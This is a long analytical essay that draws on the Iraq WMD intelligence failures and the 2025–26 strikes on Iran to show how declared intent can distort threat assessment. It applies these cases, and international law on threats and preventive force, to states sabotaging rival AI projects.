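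American and British officials rejected a denial largely because they knew little about Saddam's weapons and filled the gaps with their view of his intentions. An adviser who hears a rival declare that it seeks AI supremacy could easily do the same, because she would form a firm view of the rival's intentions from the speech before she knew much about its programme.

### The case against Saddam

Officials had good reasons to distrust Saddam Hussein. Iraq used chemical weapons extensively in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1991 its helicopters dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on Shia rebels. In April 1990 Saddam had threatened to make fire "eat up half of Israel" if Israel attacked Iraq.

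Saddam had also deceived the inspectors whom the UN sent after the 1991 Gulf War. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the report by the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, describes years of obstruction. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the country's weapons industry, fled to Jordan. The government then planted boxes of secret weapons documents on Kamil's chicken farm and invited the inspectors to find them. In July 1998 Iraqi officials snatched a record of chemical bombs used against Iran from the chief inspector's hands. The inspectors left that December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

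This history made it likely that Saddam would want banned weapons and lie about them. It did not show what he had in 2002.

That September, with Congress debating war, several senators asked the intelligence agencies for a formal estimate. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a Senate committee's later inquiry, the agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's WMD. They finished the estimate by 1 October. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, but admitted in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" about it. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes.

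The agencies disagreed about why Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminium tubes. Most thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and cited Saddam's personal interest in the purchase as part of their "compelling evidence". Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, given the huge quantity ordered, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes and how little they had done to keep the purchase secret. The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, even though it rejected the most important piece of evidence for that conclusion.

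The public versions sounded more certain. In the classified text, the agencies had written, "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which the CIA published three days later, changed this to "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts". It also left out the admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key points.

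Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, published a dossier on 24 September. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* explains that the dossier's introduction did not match its main text. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepared the government's assessments, let the discrepancy stand. According to Business Insider's *CHILCOT*, the official inquiry into the war concluded that the committee should have told Blair the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

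### What the UN inspectors reported

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the UN withdrew them on 18 March 2003. They found that Iraq's new Al Samoud missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March.

The Iraq Inquiry, led by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, described in its 2016 report what the weapons inspectors told the Security Council. On 14 February 2003 Hans Blix, who ran the chemical, biological and missile inspections, said that his teams had found no weapons of mass destruction. He said that material missing from Iraq's accounts might not exist, but that Iraq still had to answer questions about it. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had found no evidence of banned nuclear work. On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq was co-operating more, though not immediately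 or on everything, and that the remaining tasks would take "months".

In January, Blair said that incomplete co-operation would justify military action even if nobody found a weapon. On 20 February, Blix told him that full co-operation was a nebulous concept and that perhaps Iraq did not have much after all. Blix said it would be "paradoxical and absurd" if 250,000 men invaded and found very little. Blair answered that British intelligence was clear. American planners were already working towards a start date in mid-March. In March, Blair proposed tests by which the Security Council could judge Saddam's intentions, which a country could fail even if it had no weapons. The invasion began on 20 March.

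### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, led from 2004 by the former UN inspector Charles Duelfer, searched the country and questioned its captured leaders. It concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. Saddam had ordered much of the destruction in secret, and his officials had not documented it, so Iraq could not later prove the weapons were gone. The investigators could not rule out a few leftover weapons, but found nothing of military significance.

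Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once the UN lifted its sanctions. He told his secretary so in private, and he raised the salaries of his nuclear scientists tenfold between 2001 and 2003. But the investigators found no written plan and no group of officials preparing one. His main motive was fear of Iran; Israel and his standing among Arab states mattered less. The American and British governments had therefore judged his ambitions roughly correctly but greatly overestimated his existing arsenal.

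Duelfer's team concluded that Saddam had bluffed. He had to convince the UN that he had disarmed in order to escape sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to suspect that he had not. Saddam compared inspections to a blow on the wrist that disables a warrior's strong arm. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer found that the ambiguity was meant mainly to deter Iran rather than to threaten the United States. Doubt about Saddam's weapons may have made Iran more cautious, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the same doubt made the American government more willing to invade.

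Saddam's bluff also confused his own side. Until December 2002 he hinted to his generals that he had "something in his hand", and when he told them there were no weapons, their morale fell sharply. His minister for military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, knew of no weapons, but President George W. Bush spoke with such certainty, despite thin evidence, that Huwaysh began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden some.

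It is uncertain how much the bluff explains. The investigators depended heavily on prisoners who feared prosecution, and one prisoner said that Saddam never talked openly about bluffing. Iraq's most suspicious behaviour often had other motives. The government withheld the record of chemical bombs because it feared that Iran would sue for compensation. Officials hid papers about illegal purchases of conventional arms. Soldiers moved air-defence equipment to protect it from cruise missiles, and the committee dealing with the inspectors never imagined that this would look like hiding WMD. In 1998 Saddam kept inspectors out of a party headquarters because he thought they would give away his location to American bombers. Foreign intelligence services found it hard to tell such precautions from hiding weapons.

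### How assumptions became findings

In March 2005 the WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Peterson's *Intelligence and the Invasion of Iraq* reproduces the commission's explanation that the agencies had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and failed to make clear how much of their analysis was "based on assumptions, rather than good evidence". A Washington Post account, quoted in The American Conservative's *Incompetently or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed*, describes how plausible hypotheses came to be asserted as fact. Leading analysts accepted evidence of weapons at face value and dismissed contrary evidence as skilful Iraqi deception.

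Chilcot, the chairman of the Iraq Inquiry, found a similar "ingrained belief" in London. In his public statement, he divided it into three parts: that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capabilities, that it was determined to preserve and improve them, and that it could conceal its activities from inspectors. The third part made the first two hard to disprove, because anyone who believed it could attribute a fruitless search to concealment.

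Suppose an analyst in November 2002 was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons, and inspectors then searched for months and found none. How far her estimate should have fallen depends on how likely the inspectors were to find any stocks that existed.

| Chance that inspectors would find existing stocks | Chance that stocks exist after they find none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
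| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 31% |

An analyst who believed Iraq could hide weapons perfectly would have stayed in the top row whatever the inspectors reported, which is at least consistent. But treating an empty site as further proof that Iraq was hiding weapons is an error, because finding weapons and finding none cannot both make weapons more likely.

Defenders of the agencies asked the WMD Commission how anyone could have concluded that Saddam had no weapons, given his record. The question was fair, because the agencies had missed much of his nuclear programme before 1991, and an analyst who declared him disarmed in October 2002 would have had little evidence. But she could have said that he probably had some weapons and that nobody had seen them. By February 2003, she could have lowered her estimate. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer later said that Iraq's readmission of inspectors had been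 a "key indicator" that it did not have large stockpiles. Saddam let them in under threat of invasion, so the signal was imperfect, but letting them in would have been riskier if he had large stocks to hide.

The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their assessments. But according to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*, Silberman said the commission had no authority to consider how policy-makers had used the intelligence. Its findings therefore explain the agencies' mistakes better than they explain the decision to go to war.

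### Whether waiting was too dangerous

Bush responded to the Duelfer report by arguing that Saddam had been a real danger even without the weapons, because he had kept the knowledge, materials, means and intent to make them. "After 9/11 that was a risk we could not afford to take," he said, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*. Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, recall that the Bush administration feared Iraq would use any such weapons in menacing and possibly irrational ways.

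The October 2002 estimate gives this argument little support. The agencies judged that Iraq probably could not make a nuclear weapon until 2007 to 2009, though it might need only several months to a year if it obtained the bomb material abroad. They thought Baghdad was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving Washington a better reason for war, but would probably attempt attacks on American soil if it believed an invasion threatened the regime's survival. Anyone who accepted these judgements should have expected the invasion to increase the danger of an attack in the short run.

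Bush's case was stronger over the longer term. By 2000 Saddam had weakened the sanctions, and his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, thought Iraq could have WMD within two years of sanctions ending. The inspectors had returned only because an army was gathering on the border, and it could not stay there for ever. These were good reasons to want lasting inspections. But in March 2003 Blix was asking for months, and Iraq would have had little chance to build an arsenal in that time while inspectors were visiting its factories. Chilcot concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

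By 2009, the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). Suppose that waiting another six months would have avoided the war but risked an attack that killed a million people. Waiting would have led to more deaths, on average, than the war did only if the chance of that attack exceeded about 10 per cent. Nobody could promise that waiting would avoid a war, and the leaders of 2003 did not expect so many deaths, but they tended to count only the danger of leaving Saddam alone.

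### How a declaration could mislead analysts of AI

The analysts of 2002 had to infer Saddam's aims from his past. If a president announces that the country will dominate AI, a rival's analysts will start with what looks like a confession and may then read ordinary activity as confirmation. A company that guards its models against thieves will seem to be hiding a weapon, as Iraq seemed to be when it moved its air-defence equipment. A ministry's order for chips may look like part of a weapons programme, as Iraq's aluminium tubes did to people who already believed it had a nuclear programme. If the government says the chips are for hospitals, the analysts can dismiss this as deception.

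Analysts who make this mistake count the speech twice, first to raise the estimate and then to interpret everything that follows. In the earlier invented example, the speech raised the estimated chance of a real bid for dominance from 10 to 13 per cent. Suppose the adviser's analysts next report five chip purchases of a kind equally common in countries with and without such a bid. The estimate should stay at 13 per cent. If the speech leads them to treat each purchase as independent evidence that is twice as likely when the bid is real, the estimate will climb to about 83 per cent.

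She can guard against this by showing each new observation to technical staff who have not heard about the speech and asking what they make of it on its own. Before they look, she should write down which findings would lower her estimate. If she cannot think of any, she has already made up her mind. When she reports to the minister, she should put her colleagues' doubts beside the judgement they concern. The State Department's bureau considered the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but its objection appeared in an annex on page 84 of the estimate.

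## Iran's nuclear rhetoric and the strikes of 2025

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, international inspectors had been visiting those plants almost daily and had measured the uranium closest to weapons grade. The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003, by contrast, had never seen the weapons they went to war over. The argument over Iran was about what its leaders meant to do with the uranium. For decades they had said that Israel would disappear and that Iran did not want a bomb. From 2024 some of them added that Iran could build one and might change its mind.

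### Threats, denials and hints

Translators dispute the wording of Iran's best-known threat. On 26 October 2005, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told a Tehran conference called "The World Without Zionism" that Israel must be "wiped off the map", according to the English version from Iran's state broadcaster. He was quoting Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, and the Persian phrase has no word for map. The historian Juan Cole translated it as saying that the regime occupying Jerusalem must "vanish from the page of time". That sounds more like a prediction of collapse, and in the same speech Ahmadinejad cited the fall of the Soviet Union, which no foreign army had destroyed. Other translators chose stronger verbs, such as "eliminated". In every version he wanted the Israeli state to end, but the translators differ over whether he meant Iran to end it.

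Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had the final say over Iran's armed forces and nuclear policy, so his words carried more authority. In September 2015 he said that Israel would not exist in 25 years, and in June 2018 he called it a cancerous tumour to be removed. In November 2019 he said he meant abolishing the Israeli government and had nothing against Jews. Israelis could also judge his hostility by Iran's actions. Iran armed Hamas and Hezbollah, and in April and October 2024 it fired missiles directly at Israel in retaliation for Israeli killings.

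Iranian officials who deny wanting a bomb usually cite a religious ruling, or fatwa, by Khamenei. In August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that he had forbidden the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons, but it published no formal text at the time. Officials later presented his April 2010 message to a disarmament conference as the ruling, but that message explicitly forbade only the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2019 he said that building and keeping them was wrong too. A leader can also revise such a ruling. In February 2021 Iran's intelligence minister said that the fatwa forbade a bomb but that a cornered cat might behave differently from a free one.

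The denials continued until just before the bombing. On 31 May 2025 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called nuclear weapons "unacceptable", according to The Express Tribune's *Report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The next day his deputy, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran was not pursuing nuclear weapons and had no undeclared nuclear material, OPB reported in *Iranian FM stresses cooperation after watchdog report on rising uranium stockpile* (2025).

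The hints came from people close to the nuclear programme or to Khamenei. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic agency, said that Iran had crossed every scientific and technical threshold, and compared its position to having all the parts of a car. In April, as Israel weighed its response to Iran's missiles, the Revolutionary Guards commander in charge of protecting nuclear sites said that an Israeli threat to those sites could lead Iran to revise its nuclear doctrine. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said in May that Iran would have to change its doctrine if Israel threatened its existence. In November he added that Iran had the technical means to build a weapon and that only the fatwa prevented it from doing so.

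Nearly all of these remarks were conditional, which made them a kind of deterrent threat that Iran may build a bomb if it was not left alone. A government might talk this way to prepare the public for a bomb it had secretly decided to build, or only to frighten off attackers. Saddam Hussein had kept Iran guessing about his weapons to deter an attack. The remarks also weakened Iran's denials by presenting the fatwa as a policy that Iran could reverse under pressure.

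Foreign officials began treating such statements as evidence. In a February 2024 report, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi wrote that public statements in Iran about its ability to make nuclear weapons "only increase" his concerns about whether Iran had declared everything, according to Arab News' *IAEA increasingly concerned over Iran's nuclear weapon capability*. *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2024) noted that the agency had never before linked Iran's breaches of its inspection agreement so directly to the country's current ability to make a weapon. Such statements are weak evidence of undeclared material, because an official can boast of his country's skill even if it is hiding no uranium.

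### What inspectors and intelligence agencies knew

By 17 May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, almost 50 per cent more than in February, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, or about 7 atoms in every 1,000. An ideal plant would have to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 per cent, and only about 4 more to reach 90 per cent. Real centrifuges separate the isotopes less cleanly, but most of the enrichment work has been done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent.

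The agency estimates that about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for nine. Iran's plant at Fordow was making more than 34 kilograms a month, enough for another bomb every five or six weeks. No other state without nuclear weapons was producing uranium enriched to this level, and Iran had no convincing civilian use for so much of it.

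To use the uranium in a bomb, Iran would also have to turn it into metal. Inspectors who visited Isfahan in May found that Iran had installed equipment for making uranium metal but had put no nuclear material into it. Iran had therefore not made the metal there, but it might have had an undeclared plant. By February 2021, nearly three years after Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had stopped most of the extra monitoring agreed in the deal. As a result, the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and said it could never fully reconstruct the record. This made an Iranian denial less credible, especially since Iran had already built Fordow in secret.

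On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board objected that Iran had failed since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. It concluded that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it supported the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran. A few days later Grossi said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to move towards a bomb.

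On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that a decades-old taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding, which had probably emboldened those in Tehran who wanted a bomb. The agencies had thus taken this public talk into account when they concluded that Khamenei had made no decision.

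Israel disagreed. On 13 June Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had in recent months taken unprecedented steps to turn its uranium into weapons and might have a bomb within a year or even a few months. Israel said it had intelligence about Iranian work on weapon components. According to press reports that month, American officials who saw some of this evidence accepted that the research was useful for a weapon but did not think it showed that Iran had decided to build one. Some reported American estimates put Iran up to three years away from a deliverable weapon. The estimates differed partly because they covered different stages. Enriching the uranium to weapons grade might take Iran weeks, making a crude device would take months, and fitting a warhead to a missile would take longer.

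### The strikes and the reasons given for them

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's vote. Its aircraft and agents killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists and struck the enrichment plant at Natanz, the complex at Isfahan, missile sites and air defences. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and fired others at an American base in Qatar. Iranian officials counted more than 1,000 dead in Iran. The fighting ended on 24 June.

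Netanyahu justified the war by citing both Iran's declared intent and its capability. In his speech of 13 June, he said that Iran's rulers had openly called for Israel's destruction for decades and had backed their words with a nuclear programme. He invoked the Holocaust and argued that a country should believe an enemy who promises to destroy it and should stop one who builds the means to do so. The Begin doctrine, under which Israel struck Osirak, also considers both intent and capability.

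The American case rested mainly on capability. In his address on the night of the American attack, Trump said Iranians had been chanting death to America and to Israel for 40 years, but he said the objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. The next day a television interviewer asked Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon. Rubio called the question "irrelevant" because, he said, Iran had everything it needed to build one. When asked about Gabbard's testimony, Trump said he did not care what she had said. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. This claim about capability was compatible with her earlier judgement that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

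The order of events also suggests that neither the latest hints nor the inspectors' findings prompted the Israeli operation. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024. Netanyahu said he ordered preparations that November, soon after Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, and first planned to attack in April 2025. The May report on the stockpile and the June vote helped to justify a plan that already existed.

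### Why the damage assessments differed

| Date | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2025 | Trump | Iran's main enrichment sites "obliterated" |
| 24 June 2025 | Leaked preliminary report, US Defense Intelligence Agency | A delay of months |
| 25 June 2025 | CIA director | Key sites destroyed, years to rebuild |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |
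| 29 June 2025 | Grossi | Some enrichment possible within months |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | A delay of one to two years |

The CIA director was talking about rebuilding large plants, while Grossi was estimating how soon Iran could run a few centrifuges again. A state that has already enriched uranium to 60 per cent needs only a small plant to enrich it to weapons grade. The defence intelligence analysts wrote within days of the attack and reported low confidence in their estimate. Trump spoke within hours and had an obvious interest in announcing success.

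Nobody could inspect the sites or confirm where the uranium was. Araghchi had told the IAEA on 13 June that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, so it may have moved some. By 7 November 2025, Grossi was saying that Iran still had the skill and enough highly enriched uranium to build weapons, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025).

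### Lost inspections and a second war

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and Iran did not let them resume as before. Iran's parliament voted in June 2025 to suspend co-operation, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to Mehr News Agency's *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*, an Arabic report from Tehran. In November 2025, Iran cancelled a later agreement on restoring access to the bombed sites after the agency's board demanded an account of the uranium, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

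On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei on the first day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's energy shipments. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Within days they were exchanging strikes again. They agreed on 28 June to stop, as The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026) reports, but by 10 July Trump was saying the ceasefire was over. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a settlement.

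Trump has said throughout that the war of 2026 was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. That is hard to reconcile with his claim to have obliterated the programme eight months earlier. The 2025 strikes may have left more of the programme intact than he admitted, or the war may have had other aims too.

The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. Grossi said in a report of 13 November 2026 that inspectors could not verify its location or condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They also could not find 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Inspectors have reached the Bushehr power station but not Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The bombing prevented an inspection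 due the next day, and *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, the agency's inability to rule out diversion is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Treating it as evidence would be similar to the mistake analysts made in 2002 about Iraq's missing chemicals. Sources also disagree about whether Iran is restoring its plants. The Times of Israel's *Iran says its allies, China and Russia, oppose change in nuclear doctrine* refers to evidence that it is, but Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of this, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

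In November Gharibabadi said that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's conditions. On the 19th the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026). At the start of December American ships were still blockading Iran's ports.

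### The debate about leaving the treaty

Any member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iran's parliament had at least ten bills for withdrawal by November 2026. One lawmaker said that crowds who used to chant that nuclear energy was their undeniable right were now chanting the same about a warhead. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal and review Iran's defence doctrine, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

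The people who could carry this out were more cautious. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran still followed Khamenei's fatwa but that he did not know what would happen in the future. By 1 November he had said that Iran could leave the treaty if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that on 23 November the chairman of parliament's security committee said members would pass a bill urgently once the state decided. The same day a foreign ministry spokesman said the ministry had received no such decision.

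Araghchi said in November that Iran's doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it. Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father as supreme leader, had neither appeared in public nor overturned the fatwa. An adviser should therefore give Rezaei's warning more weight than the members' speeches. The whole debate suggests that support for a bomb has grown, but it does not show that Iran is building one.

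### Did the words or the uranium bring the attack?

Iran's threats against Israel helped to make Iran an enemy, but they explain little about when Israel attacked. Iranian leaders had been making such threats for decades before the air strikes, and Ahmadinejad made his most notorious one when Iran had no 60 per cent uranium. Israel probably attacked when it did because Iran was far closer to a bomb by 2025 and had much weaker air defences. One reading of the strikes is that a state invites attack if it makes hostile statements and is close to having a bomb. Japan is consistent with this reading, since it has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, enough for about a thousand bombs, and nobody threatens to attack it. But Japan is also an American ally that admits inspectors everywhere, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of what its leaders say.

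A second reading is that Iran's ambiguous statements made it a target when it was close to having a bomb, and that the strikes did not remove the danger. The hints of 2024 were meant to deter an attack, but they gave the IAEA, American intelligence and Israel another reason for alarm. Israel might well have attacked without them, given Iran's uranium stockpile. The claim that the strikes did not remove the danger has better support. Inspectors knew how much near-weapons-grade uranium Iran had before the strikes, but 18 months and two wars later they could not say where it was.

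Defenders of the strikes can reply that Iran had no known bomb in December 2026. If Fordow had kept up its pace, it alone would have added about 600 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium by then. That is a real gain, but the United States and Israel have given up a great deal for it, and they may lose it if Iran still has its stockpile and a small hidden plant. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told Reuters on 1 December that the February attack was a "clear miscalculation", but he also called Iran's bombing of its neighbours unacceptable, according to The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026).

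The case matters for AI because proponents of MAIM made the comparison themselves. In September 2025, between the two wars, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that MAIM was "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". By the usual definition, the June strikes were preventive rather than preemptive, since American intelligence did not believe that Iran had decided to build a weapon, let alone that it was about to use one. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage only to delay a dangerous project for some years while states move to a more verifiable arrangement. The strikes interrupted Iran's enrichment, but verification collapsed.

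Like Iraq in 1981, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it could not bomb American plants in return, so the sabotage was never mutual. A deterrent threat also works only if the target expects that complying will keep it safe. American agencies judged that Iran had stopped short of ordering a nuclear weapon, but American and Israeli aircraft bombed the country during negotiations. A government threatened over its AI project would have reason to ask whether halting the project would prevent an attack.

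## When law and just war theory let intent justify a threat

International law regulates threats of force as well as attacks, so even a warning may be unlawful. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

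The leading authority on threats is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. In the Court's view, threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. One of its examples is a threat meant to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths", and a national AI strategy is such a path. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, but the Court noted that no state, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, had argued that it could be legal to threaten an illegal use of force.

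This rule allows deterrence, because a state may announce that it will defend itself. Whether a conditional threat is lawful depends on what would trigger it. A government may threaten to strike a rival's data centres if the rival uses AI to attack the government's nuclear forces, provided the strike would be necessary and proportionate. It may not threaten a strike to make the rival give up its ambition to lead. A speech about dominance might prompt the first threat, but it does not affect whether that threat is lawful.

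### Sabotage short of force

Bombing a data centre is plainly force, but the cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues also describe are harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international lawyers convened by a NATO-linked centre in Estonia, treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects resemble those of conventional force. The lawyers agreed that Stuxnet, which broke Iranian centrifuges, met that standard. Malware that overheated a rival's chips until they failed would probably meet it too, but malware that quietly spoiled a model during training probably would not. Governments disagree about the cases in between.

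A threat of the milder sabotage would not breach Article 2(4), but it could breach the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide. No general treaty forbids a country from building powerful AI, so its research programme is such a matter. Ruining the programme to force a change of policy would be intervention. Refusing to sell the country chips breaks no general rule, though it may conflict with trade agreements.

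A state can sometimes justify milder sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The other state must already have broken an obligation, and the response must be proportionate, short of force and, where possible, reversible. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, which is hard to do before a covert operation. Neither declaring an ambition for AI supremacy nor training a model breaks an obligation, so the adviser's government would have no grounds for countermeasures. It would have a better case if the rival had already sabotaged its laboratories.

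The Commission also recognised a plea of necessity, for a state that can protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" only by breaking an obligation. Necessity doesn't require the other side to have done wrong or to mean any harm, so it suits the fear that a laboratory will lose control of its system. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the Court accepted that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is certain to arrive, but it rejected Hungary's plea. Hardly anything about superintelligence is certain. A state that has contributed to a danger also cannot rely on the plea, which is a problem for any government that is itself racing to build advanced AI. Necessity cannot excuse an unlawful use of force either.

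### How close the attack must be

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 allows a state to strike before it is attacked. Those who think it does usually start from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a force loyal to Britain crossed the Niagara River, drove off the crew and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

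Some scholars doubt that Webster's formula was ever customary law, and the rebellion was already under way when the ship burned. But the Nuremberg judges relied on the formula in 1946 to reject Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. Under the formula, an enemy's intent matters only as evidence that he is about to attack.

The US National Security Strategy of 2002 gave intent a much larger role. Its fifth chapter, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, observed that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces as the sign of an imminent attack. Terrorists and "rogue states" could attack without one, so the strategy proposed to adapt imminence to adversaries' "capabilities and objectives". The United States would act even if it did not know when or where the attack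 would come. Yet even this permissive doctrine cited conduct as well as declared intent, since the chapter opens with George W. Bush saying that America's enemies "have declared this very intention" and have been caught seeking weapons of mass destruction.

The doctrine has fared badly as law. The United States justified its invasion of Iraq the following year mainly by citing existing Security Council resolutions. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general responded that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

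In 2012, Sir Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a middle position in a set of principles on attacks by non-state groups such as terrorists. To decide whether an attack is imminent, a government should consider how immediate the threat is, how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less harm to others. Intent matters because it affects how probable the attack is. The government need not know exactly where the attack will happen, but it must have a "reasonable and objective basis" for expecting one. Critics object that Bethlehem treats the opinions of powerful states as if they were the practice of all states.

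An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, applies Bethlehem's factors to Iran and argues that Israel could take Iran's leaders "at their word". It also cites Iran's missile attacks and use of proxies, which have no equivalent in most AI rivalries.

| Evidence about the rival | *Caroline* formula | 2002 strategy | Bethlehem principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration of AI supremacy | Fails | Fails, because the rival must also be seeking dangerous weapons | Fails, because there is no attack to assess |
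| A declaration and a large training project | Fails | Arguable, if superintelligence counts as a weapon of mass destruction | Probably fails, because nothing shows that an armed attack is likely |
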